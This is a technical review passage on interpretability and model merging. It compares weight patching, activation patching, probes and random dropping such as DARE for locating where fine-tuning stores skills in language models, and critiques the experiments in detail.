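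The team measures an internal sign that the model has registered the instruction, because the effect on the text itself is awkward to measure. If the instruction is to answer entirely in capitals, for example, changing a single neuron will rarely turn a failure into a success, and the next token alone is weak evidence of whether the model will keep writing in capitals. They run the tuned model on the same prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference in the residual stream at a chosen position. This gives a direction, v, at each layer. They use the layer where adding v to the base model's activations is most effective at making it follow the instruction, which is layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model.

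Let F(θ, x) be the similarity between v and the residual stream at that layer when a network with weights θ reads input x. If m selects the weights of component c, its score is the average over inputs of

E(c) = [F(θ₀ + m ⊙ τ, x) − F(θ₀, x)] / [F(θ_fine-tuned, x) − F(θ₀, x)]

If the similarity is 0.10 in the base model, 0.60 in the tuned model and 0.11 after transplanting a neuron, the transplant closes 2% of the gap. This percentage is the transplant score, calculated with an internal measure of behaviour.

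The measure is reasonable for the instructions in the study. Adding v to the base models' activations brought them close to the tuned models' accuracy, and in a few cases slightly above it. But Sun and colleagues started from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and kept only the six whose directions were strong enough to use: avoid commas, add a title, write several sections, use quotation marks, highlight sections, and write in capitals. Models may represent the other instructions less cleanly, so the findings may not apply to them.

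The choice of unit also affects what the method can find. For a neuron, the method replaces all the incoming and outgoing weights. For a head, it replaces only the output weights and the query weights, which help determine which tokens the head attends to. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in newer Llama models (three heads per set in the smallest). This is a sensible way to keep heads separate, but Panigrahi and colleagues found their grafted weights concentrated in the value matrices. If instruction tuning also relied on value matrices, the head scores would not reflect that.

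Weight transplants need two models with the same architecture. Like any analysis of a task vector, they miss components that fine-tuning left unchanged.

### A shortcut for ranking neurons

The smallest of the three models has about 229,000 neurons, so testing them one at a time is slow. The team therefore also estimates a component's score from a single gradient calculation:

E(c) ≈ average of [Σ Δθₚ · ∂F/∂θₚ] / [F(θ_fine-tuned, x) − F(θ₀, x)]

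The sum covers the component's weights. Δθₚ is how much fine-tuning changed weight p, and ∂F/∂θₚ is how fast the similarity would rise if that weight moved slightly from its base value. The search for grafting masks relied on the same product of weight change and gradient. The estimate is enormously faster, but it doesn't always pick the same components:

| Model | Agreement on the top 20 heads | Agreement on the top 1,000 neurons | Time for exact patching of neurons | Time for the estimate |
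|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

All these figures are far above chance. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from the smallest model would have about four neurons in common. Still, in the largest model the estimate picks the wrong neuron about half the time.

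The estimate can fail because a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the base weights. Suppose a component outputs max(0, w) and fine-tuning moves w from −1 to 2. Its output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. The ranking could similarly miss neurons that are nearly inactive in the base model.

The findings about neurons depend mostly on the estimate. The team used exact patching mainly for heads and ran it on neurons only in a limited number of cases, to compare its speed and rankings with the estimate's.

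### Middle-layer heads and shallow neurons

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with cross-model activation patching, scoring both by the same direction, v. For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers and some neurons near them, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers. Few components ranked highly under both methods, and the pattern was similar in all three model sizes.

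The team then tested the top-ranked components in groups. They removed a group from the tuned model to see whether it stopped following the instruction ("ablation"), and copied the group's tuned weights into the base model to see whether it started ("restoration"). They treated components before and after the layer where they measure v separately. On the capitals task in the smallest model, the results were roughly these:

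| Components | Effect of ablation | Effect of restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Early heads ranked by activation patching | Sharp loss | Limited recovery |
| Early neurons ranked by weight patching | Larger loss | Much stronger recovery |
| Late heads | Loss in some cases | Weak recovery |
| Late neurons | Rapid loss | Large recovery |

No single early neuron contributed much to the behaviour, but the behaviour collapsed abruptly once enough of them were removed. The late neurons had more additive effects, and their output vectors promoted tokens related to the instruction.

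Sun and colleagues interpret this to mean that early neurons produce the instruction signal, middle-layer heads collect and route it, and late neurons turn it into text. On this view, the methods are compatible because weight patching finds where fine-tuning encoded the behaviour, while activation patching finds the points through which the signal has to pass.

If that is right, the early neurons should be supplying the middle heads. To check, the team took the top 20 heads from activation patching and traced back from each one to the 200 neurons whose weight changes did most to produce what the head needs. They then measured how many of these neurons weight patching had also found:

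| Model | Average overlap, all 20 heads | Average overlap, best head for each instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The overlap varied by instruction. In the smallest model, the average overlap over 20 heads was 0.51 for writing in capitals but 0.25 for avoiding commas. The overlap hardly changed when the team compared the top 5,000 neurons instead.

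The neurons also seem partly specific to each instruction. Different instructions shared few top-ranked neurons. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction (less than 1% of the smallest model's total) usually improved the base model most on that instruction, though often somewhat on others too.

### Two stages of one mechanism, or two methods that disagree?

The lack of overlap could also arise because one or both methods are unreliable, so it doesn't establish a division of labour. But the disagreement has the form we would expect if Sun's reading were right. The toy network with ten neurons and one head produces the same pattern, with activation patching favouring the place where many small changes combine. The heads also behave like routers, attending much more to the words of the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model.

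The restoration test transplants weights, so it favors a ranking that was also built by transplanting weights. Activation patching showed only that the heads' outputs matter, and a head's output can matter even if its weights haven't changed. Limited recovery from the heads' weights is therefore not evidence against activation patching. The comparison of heads with neurons is also uneven, because the team often restored the same percentage of each. In the smallest model, 5% of the neurons have about four times as many replaceable weights as 5% of the heads.

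Tracing has a related problem because it also multiplies each neuron's weight changes by a gradient, to measure how much they add to the input a head depends on. By the chain rule, this measure is closely related to the neuron's own estimated score, so the two lists would share some neurons even if the heads had no special role. An overlap of 0.35 is well above what random lists would give, but tracing back from randomly chosen heads would be a fairer baseline.

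Ablation is harder to interpret because what the loss from ablating heads shows depends on how the ablation is done. If ablation silences a head completely, the loss shows that the signal passes through it, as the routing account predicts. If ablation restores the base model's weights, the loss shows that the behaviour depends on how fine-tuning changed the head, so the head stores part of the behaviour. *Weight Patching* describes ablation as a replacement of weights, which suggests that the heads do store part of it. But restored neurons worked fairly well alongside the base model's own heads, which fits the routing account better.

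The evidence for the early neurons is good because their tuned weights produce much of the behaviour, and removing them destroys it. The evidence that the heads only route information is weaker. Fine-tuning may have changed the heads in ways that help only when the neurons have changed too, and transplanting the heads alone can't detect that. It would help to transplant the neurons first and then measure how much the heads' weights add.

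### Fine-tuned weights at some positions only

Nief and colleagues also separate sources from routes, using a method called dynamic weight grafting that switches between two sets of weights as the model processes text. It might use the fine-tuned weights for the words of a name and the base weights everywhere else. Unlike patching an activation, switching weights lets the information that has already arrived continue through the network.

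They fine-tuned four models, including Gemma and GPT-2 XL, on facts about 1,000 invented films with real actors. A test sentence named one actor, and the model had to supply the co-star. The fine-tuned model could retrieve this fact while reading the first actor's name, just before producing the answer, or both. The team counted an answer as correct if the right name began with one of the model's five most likely next tokens:

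| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and the last token before the answer | Nearly as good as the fine-tuned model |
| All positions except those two | Close to zero |
| Only one of the two | Enough for some models and sentences |

The two positions together are sufficient, and at least one is necessary. When either position alone is enough, the model resembles the sum network. For instance, GPT-2 XL still did fairly well with base weights at the last token, while the other models' performance dropped almost to zero.

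Every layer is active at the last token, so tracing an effect to that position does not identify the component responsible. To narrow it down, the team trained a second model on sentences of the same form that left out the tested facts, so it learned the format of the task but not the answers. Recall worked with this model's attention weights, but the MLP layers near the end of the network had to come from the model that had learned the facts. This control is valuable because it separates the effect of learning the facts from the effect of learning what kind of answer to give, which a plain task vector combines.

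So the weights that matter for these facts include late MLP layers, while Sun and colleagues propose that the source for instructions is in early ones. The results are compatible because they concern different behaviours, but they give reason not to treat "early neurons store, later heads route" as a general rule.

### Merging with the scores

Researchers have also used interventions like these to decide how to merge models. If a method has found the weights that matter, protecting those weights during merging should improve the result.

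*Activated Parameter Locating via Causal Intervention for Model Merging* (Kong, Zhang and Wang, 2024) introduced an early method, known as APL. It adapts causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to find where a model recalls facts, to intervene on weights instead of activations. For each layer of an expert, APL resets the weights to their base values and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls on a few examples. APL therefore tests weights by resetting them, whereas weight patching tests them by transplanting them. APL can also estimate the effect of a reset from the weight change and the gradient. Using this estimate lowered average accuracy by less than half a point in one set of tests.

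APL then drops changes at random, as DARE does, but drops fewer of them from important layers. It can also give more weight to experts that differ more from the base model in their predictions. Kong and colleagues merged six Llama-2 experts and measured average accuracy:

| Method | All experts weighted equally | Experts weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.15 | 75.57 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 70.42 | 75.71 |
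| Task arithmetic with APL | 70.63 | 76.25 |

Locating the important layers added 0.2 or 0.5 points compared with dropping changes at random. Weighting the experts added more than 5 points, but that step doesn't locate anything inside an expert. The whole gain in task arithmetic came from one paraphrase task, on which the equally weighted merge did worse than guessing.

APL made more difference when Kong and colleagues compressed a single expert. Random dropping worked about as well as APL until more than 95% of the changes were removed, after which APL was better, especially at 99.5%. APL's importance scores may well be meaningful, but an ordinary merge seems to keep enough of every layer that they don't matter much.

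Sun and colleagues use their scores more aggressively. For each head and neuron, they weight each expert's change in proportion to that expert's score, counting negative scores as zero. If a neuron scores 0.03 for a coding expert, 0.01 for an instruction expert and −0.02 for a mathematics expert, the merged neuron takes three quarters of the coding expert's change, one quarter of the instruction expert's and none of the mathematics expert's. If no expert has a positive score, they weight all the experts equally.

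They merged experts built on Llama-2-13B and averaged the results of six benchmarks. The last two columns leave out IFEval and average the other five:

| Experts merged | Weight patching | Best other method | Weight patching, without IFEval | Best other method, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code + instruction | 37.75 | 34.53 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code + mathematics | 33.16 | 33.74 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
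| Instruction + mathematics | 37.65 | 36.74 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.79 | 36.99 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

Weight patching had the best average in three of the four combinations, all of which include the instruction expert. When IFEval is excluded from the average, it leads in none. It was usually close to the best method on code, mathematics and general knowledge, so it improved instruction-following without a large loss in those skills. But the team developed the method on six instructions taken from IFEval, and it had no comparable advantage in the scores for the other skills.

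Even the IFEval result is hard to explain by location alone. The merge of the code and instruction experts scored 54.0, while the instruction expert scored only 35.5. If the method only preserved the weights that carry instruction-following, the merged model should do about as well as the expert, not 18 points better. Plain averaging of the same two experts also beat the instruction expert, with 40.3, so combining them evidently helps in a way that has little to do with finding the right neurons.

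The gain over plain averaging shows that unequal shares can help. The team could test whether the located neurons are responsible by shuffling the scores among the neurons in each layer and merging again. Each expert would keep about the same influence in each layer, but the scores would no longer match the neurons they were computed for. If the shuffled merge did equally well, the benefit would come from the balance between layers and experts, as most of it did in Kong's experiment.

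## Merging compared with probes and other measurements of activations

Weight transplants and activation patching both change a network and measure the effect. Studying the activations of an unmodified network often takes fewer resources. Researchers may train a classifier to predict some property from the activations, or compare the activations of two models on the same inputs.

### What a probe measures

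A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 10 of a language model carries information about verb tense. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the activation vector h at layer 10 for each, and labels each sentence as past or present. She then keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the others. If this linear probe works on new sentences, layer 10 carries the tense in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The toxicity classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on GPT-2 was a probe.

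High accuracy alone proves little, because a probe can learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Barez and colleagues point out that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe relied on task-relevant structure. In one of Hewitt and Liang's comparisons, probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from a random representation as from a layer of ELMo, an early language model, but the ELMo probe had much higher selectivity.

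Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews attempts to test this by intervening on the model's activations. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and deleted the directions they found. Removing an easily probed property did not always hurt the model's predictions. But Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's subject–verb agreement by adjusting activations using a probe's gradients, so probes sometimes do find something the model uses. A failed probe is also weak evidence. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

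Probes have the same drawback as activation patching when they are used to locate weights. Once an early layer has added the tense to the residual stream, probes may find it in every later layer. Eliasof (2026), in *CrossMean*, makes a related point about merged models, where each layer receives its input from other merged layers. Probing single attention heads is more precise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains one probe per head and then intervenes on the heads with the most accurate probes. But a head's probe can be accurate even if the head only passes on what earlier components computed, as the head in the ten-neuron toy network does.

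### Does working with weights avoid the dependence on data?

Khan and colleagues argue that findings from activation analyses may not generalise because they depend on the inputs researchers run through the model. They cite tests in which written explanations of neurons were often inaccurate and failed to predict the effects of interventions. However, these tests don't show that the choice of inputs caused the failures.

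Studies of probes provide more direct evidence. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for the proficiency of language learners performed 37.9% worse on texts from other collections, apparently because they relied on language and topic. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes transferred poorly between datasets, although new probes trained on each dataset separately worked. The activations still contained information about correctness, but encoded it differently in different datasets.

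However, most of the evidence from merging also depends on data. Panigrahi and He both fitted their masks to labelled examples, and Sun scored neurons on prompts for six instructions. Khan and colleagues list several merging methods as "data-aware". One of these, RegMean, chooses each layer's merged weights so that its outputs match the experts' outputs on their own data. Another, AdaMerging, learns its scaling factors from unlabelled test inputs, yet Khan and colleagues present it as an alternative to activation-based techniques. Masks and probes also overlap, since Belinkov describes a probe by Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush that learns a mask on the model's weights.

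Some masks, such as those that keep the largest weight changes, need no data, so they can't be overfit to a dataset. But learning anything about behaviour from such a mask requires building the masked model and testing it on data.

One advantage of transplanting weights is that it produces a complete model, which anyone can test on new inputs without further fitting. The QNLI graft, for example, did better than the full fine-tuned model on a related dataset that was not used to choose its mask. When a probe fails on new inputs, the information may be missing from the activations, or the probe may have relied on the wrong cue.

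### Benchmarks and probes on the same merged models

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, tested merged models with benchmarks and probes. They merged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in instructions separately with two others of the same family and size, one specialised in mathematics and the other in code. They used five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, TIES combined with DARE, and SLERP, which moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line.

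The ten merged models were tested on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. Linear probes were also trained on the last layer's activations for more than 160 linguistic tasks, in areas such as morphology (the structure of words), syntax and semantics.

On the benchmarks, the merged models mostly scored between their parents, and on hard mathematics problems they did worse than both. On the probes, however, nearly every merge of the instruction and mathematics models encoded more information about morphology and syntax than either parent. The gain was smaller for merges with the code model, and information about semantics, reasoning and discourse changed less. Simple methods such as SLERP and averaging did better than TIES and DARE on both kinds of test, though the gap was smaller on the probes.

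Benchmark scores and probe results correlated weakly. The strongest correlations, for morphology and syntax, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation. It is also hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of ten merged models and a few parents.

A weak correlation is not very surprising, because the probes tested knowledge of language while the merges combined skills in mathematics and code. A model could encode word endings perfectly and still fail at algebra. The study shows that a merge can make some information easier to decode without improving behaviour, but not whether the merged models still encoded what they needed for mathematics. Sigrist and Waldis also probed only the last layer, so their results can't show how encoding differs between layers.

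### Which expert a merged model resembles

Comparing activations directly doesn't require choosing a property to probe for. In *SE-Merging*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) merged eight CLIP image classifiers by task arithmetic, with a scaling factor of 0.3. They ran each test image through the merged model and through eight comparison models, each made by adding 0.3 times one task vector to the base model. At every layer, they checked which comparison model's activations were closest to the merged model's.

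For nearly every image, the closest model in the last layers was the one for the image's own task, which guessing would pick one time in eight. For most tasks, the match was less reliable in early layers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the merged model adapts to the relevant expert for each input. This is roughly what weight disentanglement would look like inside the network.

But the closest model's activations may still be far from the merged model's. Suppose there are only two tasks and their effects add up. On an image from task A, A's weight changes shift the activations by 5 units and B's shift them by 4. The merged model's activations include both shifts, so they are 4 units from those of the model with only A's changes and 5 units from those of the model with only B's. The test counts this as a match with A, even though B's changes moved the activations almost as far as A's.

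*Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) measured the distance between the activations of merged and individual models. On a set of satellite images, the average distance was 0.30 after task arithmetic, and adding a task-specific module reduced it to 0.13. So the merged model had not reproduced the individual model's activations exactly.

The match is still useful. For each image, Chen and colleagues used it to give more weight to the closest model's task vector. This raised the smaller CLIP model's average accuracy from 70.1% to 85.0%, compared with 90.5% for the separate experts. The researchers acknowledge that the match fails for some inputs.

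The match could improve with depth even if the task-specific changes to the weights were spread evenly across the layers. If all twelve layers of a network added the same small task-specific shift to the residual stream, the total shift would be twelve times as large after the last layer as after the first, so the tasks would be easier to tell apart there. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers hold shared representations and deeper ones hold task-specific ones. That may be true of the activations, but it doesn't show that the task-specific weights are in the late layers. Transplanting only the late layers would be a better test.

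Some measures of similarity cannot locate features in particular neurons even in principle. Crisostomi compares networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same inputs, and HSIC measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in the other. CKA is 1 when the representations are equivalent, and reordering the neurons doesn't change it, so a network and a copy of it with two neurons swapped score 1 even though those features are in different places. This makes CKA convenient for comparing networks whose neurons don't match by position, but it discards the information about where features are, which is needed to locate components.

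### Predicting which merges fail

Activations may be more useful than task vectors for predicting whether a merge will work. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on eight language tasks and merged each of the 28 pairs with five methods. Four measures of conflict between task vectors, including how often their signs differed, did not correlate significantly with the drop in accuracy. For every method except DARE, the drop correlated significantly with the distance between the two models' last-layer activations.

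This is evidence against the idea that conflicts between individual weights explain most failures. But the 28 pairs come from only eight models, and a few tasks may account for much of the correlation. When the team merged all eight models by averaging, accuracy fell most on WNLI and QQP, whose models also had activations unusually far from the others'.

Cao and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. If two experts' activations for the same input are 10 units apart, any merged model's activations must be at least 5 units from one expert's. They prove a general version of this limit. However, a merged model can be far from expert B on expert A's inputs without harm, because it only has to resemble each expert on that expert's own inputs, as it roughly did in Chen's experiment.

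Zhu found that removing the interaction between two tasks did not repair a collapsed merge. Zhu also tested a ratio computed from the model's output. It is the difference between the merged model's next-token probabilities and those expected if the tasks' effects simply added up, divided by the size of their separate effects. In collapsed merges, this ratio varied by at most 0.015 across four merging methods, while the methods' behaviour scores varied by 0.6 to 0.9, so the ratio was almost no help in identifying which method had worked best.

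Two measures of how far the merged model's activations had moved did much better, ranking the four methods correctly or nearly so with all three training seeds. One resembled the "representation bias" in *SurgeryV2* (2024), the distance between the activations of merged and individual models. Results were similar for a larger model on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a perfect ranking in one run is modest evidence, but the agreement across runs makes luck less likely.

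The output measure also depended heavily on the format of the prompts. Putting the same coding prompts into a standard instruction template reduced the measure about twentyfold. The interaction itself had not shrunk, but the template had made the tasks' separate effects about 13 times larger, so the interaction looked small by comparison. The same merged model can therefore look almost free of interference or not, depending on how the researcher writes the prompt, which is the problem that Khan and colleagues worry about.

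Measuring the interaction layer by layer doesn't reveal its source either. A large interaction at layer 25, for example, is no reason to attribute it to that layer's weights. Zhu estimated that about 69% of the interaction at a layer was carried over from earlier layers. Late layers also amplified the interaction they received by about 8% each, enough to double it over nine layers. When Zhu removed the interaction at layer 3 or 8, the tasks' separate effects recreated almost all of it by the end of the network.

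*Demystifying Mergeability* used a weighted sum of 28 measures to predict how much accuracy each merge of two models would keep. It fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs by five methods, and tested the predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. The average correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the CLIP model, so the measures explained roughly 20 to 50% of the variation.

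The distance between the two models' gradients predicted how well they merged under every method, with more similar gradients giving better merges. Other measures mattered only for some methods. In one CLIP model, plain averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE had the same five most important measures, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different set. This is odd because averaging and task arithmetic differ only in their scaling factor. If changing the scale changes which properties predict success, a failed merge can't simply be a sign that two experts store their skills in the same place.

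Leaving out the activation measures did not change the predictions in one CLIP model and lowered the average correlation by 0.06 in the other. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 and 0.13 in the two models. This seems to conflict with Cao's result, but the study compared only average activations over a small set of images, which may hide differences on individual inputs. It also averaged its layer-by-layer measures over the whole network, so an engineer could use even a perfect prediction from them to choose which models to merge, but not to find which layers matter.

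### Information that is present and weights that changed

Probes and transplants can give different answers about the same model without either being wrong. Suppose that a language model has one direction in its residual stream that is positive for medical questions and negative for all others. A later neuron adds a disclaimer to the answer whenever this signal exceeds 5. Fine-tuning changes a single weight, which makes the signal ten times stronger:

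| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for a medical question | 1 | 10 |
| Signal for any other question | −1 | −10 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for medical questions | 100% | 100% |
| Adds a disclaimer to medical answers | No | Yes |

The probe finds no difference between the models, and it correctly shows that the base model already distinguished medical questions from others. The task vector could not show this, because the weights responsible did not change. Transplanting the one changed weight produces the disclaimers, so the transplant identifies what fine-tuning added.

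It therefore makes sense to probe the base model before interpreting a task vector. If the base model already encodes the relevant information, the changed weights may only trigger or amplify it, as in Olmo's mathematics training. If the information becomes decodable only after fine-tuning, transplanting the weight changes from earlier layers can test which changes produce it. Probes can also help diagnose a failed merge. If the merged model still encodes what a task requires, the problem may be in the later weights that turn this information into an answer.

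## Whether other weights would do as well

A transplant can show that certain weight changes are enough to produce a behaviour, but other changes might have been enough too. DARE gives good reason to take this seriously, because it discards most of a task vector at random and usually does little harm.

### Keeping a random tenth of a task vector

Larger models can lose more of their weight changes without performing badly. Yu and colleagues applied DARE to WizardMath, a family of language models fine-tuned on mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter version still performed well after DARE dropped 99% of its weight changes, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

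Rescaling preserves the expected shift in a neuron's weighted sum, but any single draw misses it. If cⱼ is the amount that the change to weight j adds to the sum, the typical error (one standard deviation) is

√(p/(1 − p) · Σ cⱼ²)

which depends heavily on how many weights share the work. Suppose fine-tuning shifts two neurons by the same total amount:

| | 1,000 changes that add 0.001 each | 10 changes that add 0.1 each |
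|---|---|---|
| Total shift before dropping | 1 | 1 |
| Expected shift after dropping and rescaling | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error when p = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Typical error when p = 0.99 | 0.31 | 3.1 |

With p = 0.9, the second neuron loses all ten changes in about 35% of draws. DARE works when many weights each contribute a little to the skill, and in that case no particular tenth of them holds it.

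DARE's success is evidence against locating skills in particular weights, but not against locating them in layers or heads. DARE drops about nine-tenths of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, but it does so throughout the network, so every layer keeps roughly its usual effect. A skill that fine-tuning had put entirely in one layer could easily survive this.

### When random dropping fails

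Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, prove a limit on the error in a single draw. When p is above one half, the error is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no larger than

√(2p/(1 − p)) · √(Σ cⱼ²) · √(ln(2/γ))

For γ = 0.05, the limit is 2.7 times the typical error. The limit rises with the drop rate and with the size of the individual contributions.

BERT shows how badly this can go. Deng and colleagues dropped 99% of the changes from two fine-tuned models, one for SST-2 and one for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical on which guessing scores about 0:

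| | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes kept | 56.2 | 90.3 |
| 99% dropped, the rest multiplied by 100 | 4.3 | 51.0 |
| 99% dropped, with a multiplier chosen on validation data | 49.0 | 85.6 |

Most of the damage came from the multiplier. A smaller multiplier makes the average shift too small, but it also reduces the noise. The multipliers that disturbed the output least were about 55 for CoLA and 30 for SST-2. If a random subset fails, the researcher may only have scaled it badly.

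The choice of base model matters as well. WizardCoder is a programming model fine-tuned from a version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with additional training on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the base and dropped just 10% of the differences, the model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.4% to zero.

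Choosing weights by the size of their change is not reliably better than choosing them at random. Yu and colleagues found that dropping changes at random usually beat keeping the largest ones, especially at high drop rates. Deng and colleagues found that selecting by importance can do better when the changes are large. Rescaling also affects the two kinds of subset differently. When Yu's team kept the largest 30% of changes in a 7-billion-parameter model and rescaled them, its GSM8K score fell from 46.7% to 0.4%. The largest changes probably already supply much of the total shift, so scaling them up overshoots it.

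Recovering a skill from a small subset of weights is weak evidence of its location unless random subsets of the same size, properly rescaled, do worse. Panigrahi's regions probably pass this test, since random masks of 0.01% recovered almost nothing and rescaling them to restore their expected effect would take a multiplier of 10,000. It is less clear whether the 1% masks that He and colleagues used would pass, because a random 1% can do well on SST-2.

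### Learning a task in a place and storing it there

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, chose random weights before training instead of after it. They froze the rest of the network and fine-tuned only the chosen weights, which all came from the attention layers' query and value matrices. The table shows average scores on eleven language tasks, with 1,000 training examples each, for three sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta:

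| Share of weights trained | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the smallest model, 0.001% of the weights is about 1,250. Their positions matter somewhat, because training whole columns of a matrix worked less well than training scattered weights. Very small masks also fell further short of full training when there was more data. On the full training set of one reading-comprehension task, the middle model scored 81.2% with all weights trained, 80.1% with 0.1% of them trained, and 72.2% with 0.001%.

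It would be easy to conclude that a random thousandth of the network stores each task. But, as with BitFit, ordinary fine-tuning might hardly have used these weights. A simple model makes the difference concrete. Suppose a network's output depends on the sum of 10,000 weights, and the task requires this sum to rise by 1:

| | Train all 10,000 weights | Train a random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each trained weight | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
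| Total rise in the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Distance moved in weight space | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Rise after transplanting only those 100 weights into the base | 0.01 | 1 |

The 100 weights can learn the whole task, but after ordinary fine-tuning they hold 1% of it. The model also reproduces two of Xu and Zhang's observations. Networks trained with sparser masks needed much larger learning rates, because each weight had to move further, and they ended up further from the base model even though fewer weights had moved. When Xu and Zhang fine-tuned Llama 2 on SST-2, the best learning rate was 0.000001 for the full network and 0.05 for a 0.001% mask.

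Random masking therefore shows that many different sets of weights could hold a task. The CLIP experiment that gave each task its own random share of the weights also supports this. Neither result shows where training puts a task when it is free to change any weight.

### Changing a fact in layers that do not seem to store it

Researchers who edit facts in language models encountered this problem early. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layer where a model appears to store the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could already complete correctly.

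The researchers located each fact by causal tracing. Given the text "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the model predicts "Spain". Adding random noise to the vectors for the university's name destroys that prediction. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measured what fraction of the lost probability returned. A high fraction suggests that those layers carry the fact.

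To edit a fact, they used ROME, a method that alters one MLP layer's output matrix so that the model gives a false answer, such as "Sweden". They measured success by the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. They repeated the edit at nine layers spread through the network.

If edits worked best where the fact was stored, layers with strong tracing effects should have had higher rewrite scores. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The team also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

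| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains only another 0.1 percentage points of the variation in rewrite score. Part of the reason is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to explain. But tracing helped only slightly more when the team measured success on paraphrased prompts, which left more to explain. There, the layer explained 28% of the variation and tracing added 2.4 points.

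Hase and colleagues also tried making the task more like causal tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, and replaced the true answer with the one the model gives for a noisy prompt. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing helped most when the model had to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, but it added only 3.2 points. The results were similar for 74 facts that seemed concentrated in a few layers, for a second dataset, and for GPT-2 XL. However, all the facts were short statements, and both models are small by current standards.

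Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Changing the weights in one part of a merged model can therefore produce a behaviour that was never stored there. Suppose a merged model solves mathematics problems with an expert's changes in layers 5 to 10 only. Those changes are sufficient, but changes in layers 15 to 20 might also have been, and the weights that the base model itself uses for mathematics might be in other layers.

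### When location does help

Causal tracing may be the wrong way to choose a location. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that methods based on a model's output tend to find the components that extract a fact and put it into words. They looked instead for the MLP layers that first retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where the accuracy of a probe for the sport rose rapidly.

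The team then fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They restricted training to the retrieval layers, to components found by tracing, or to random components, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. Edits to the retrieval layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where models edited this way chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

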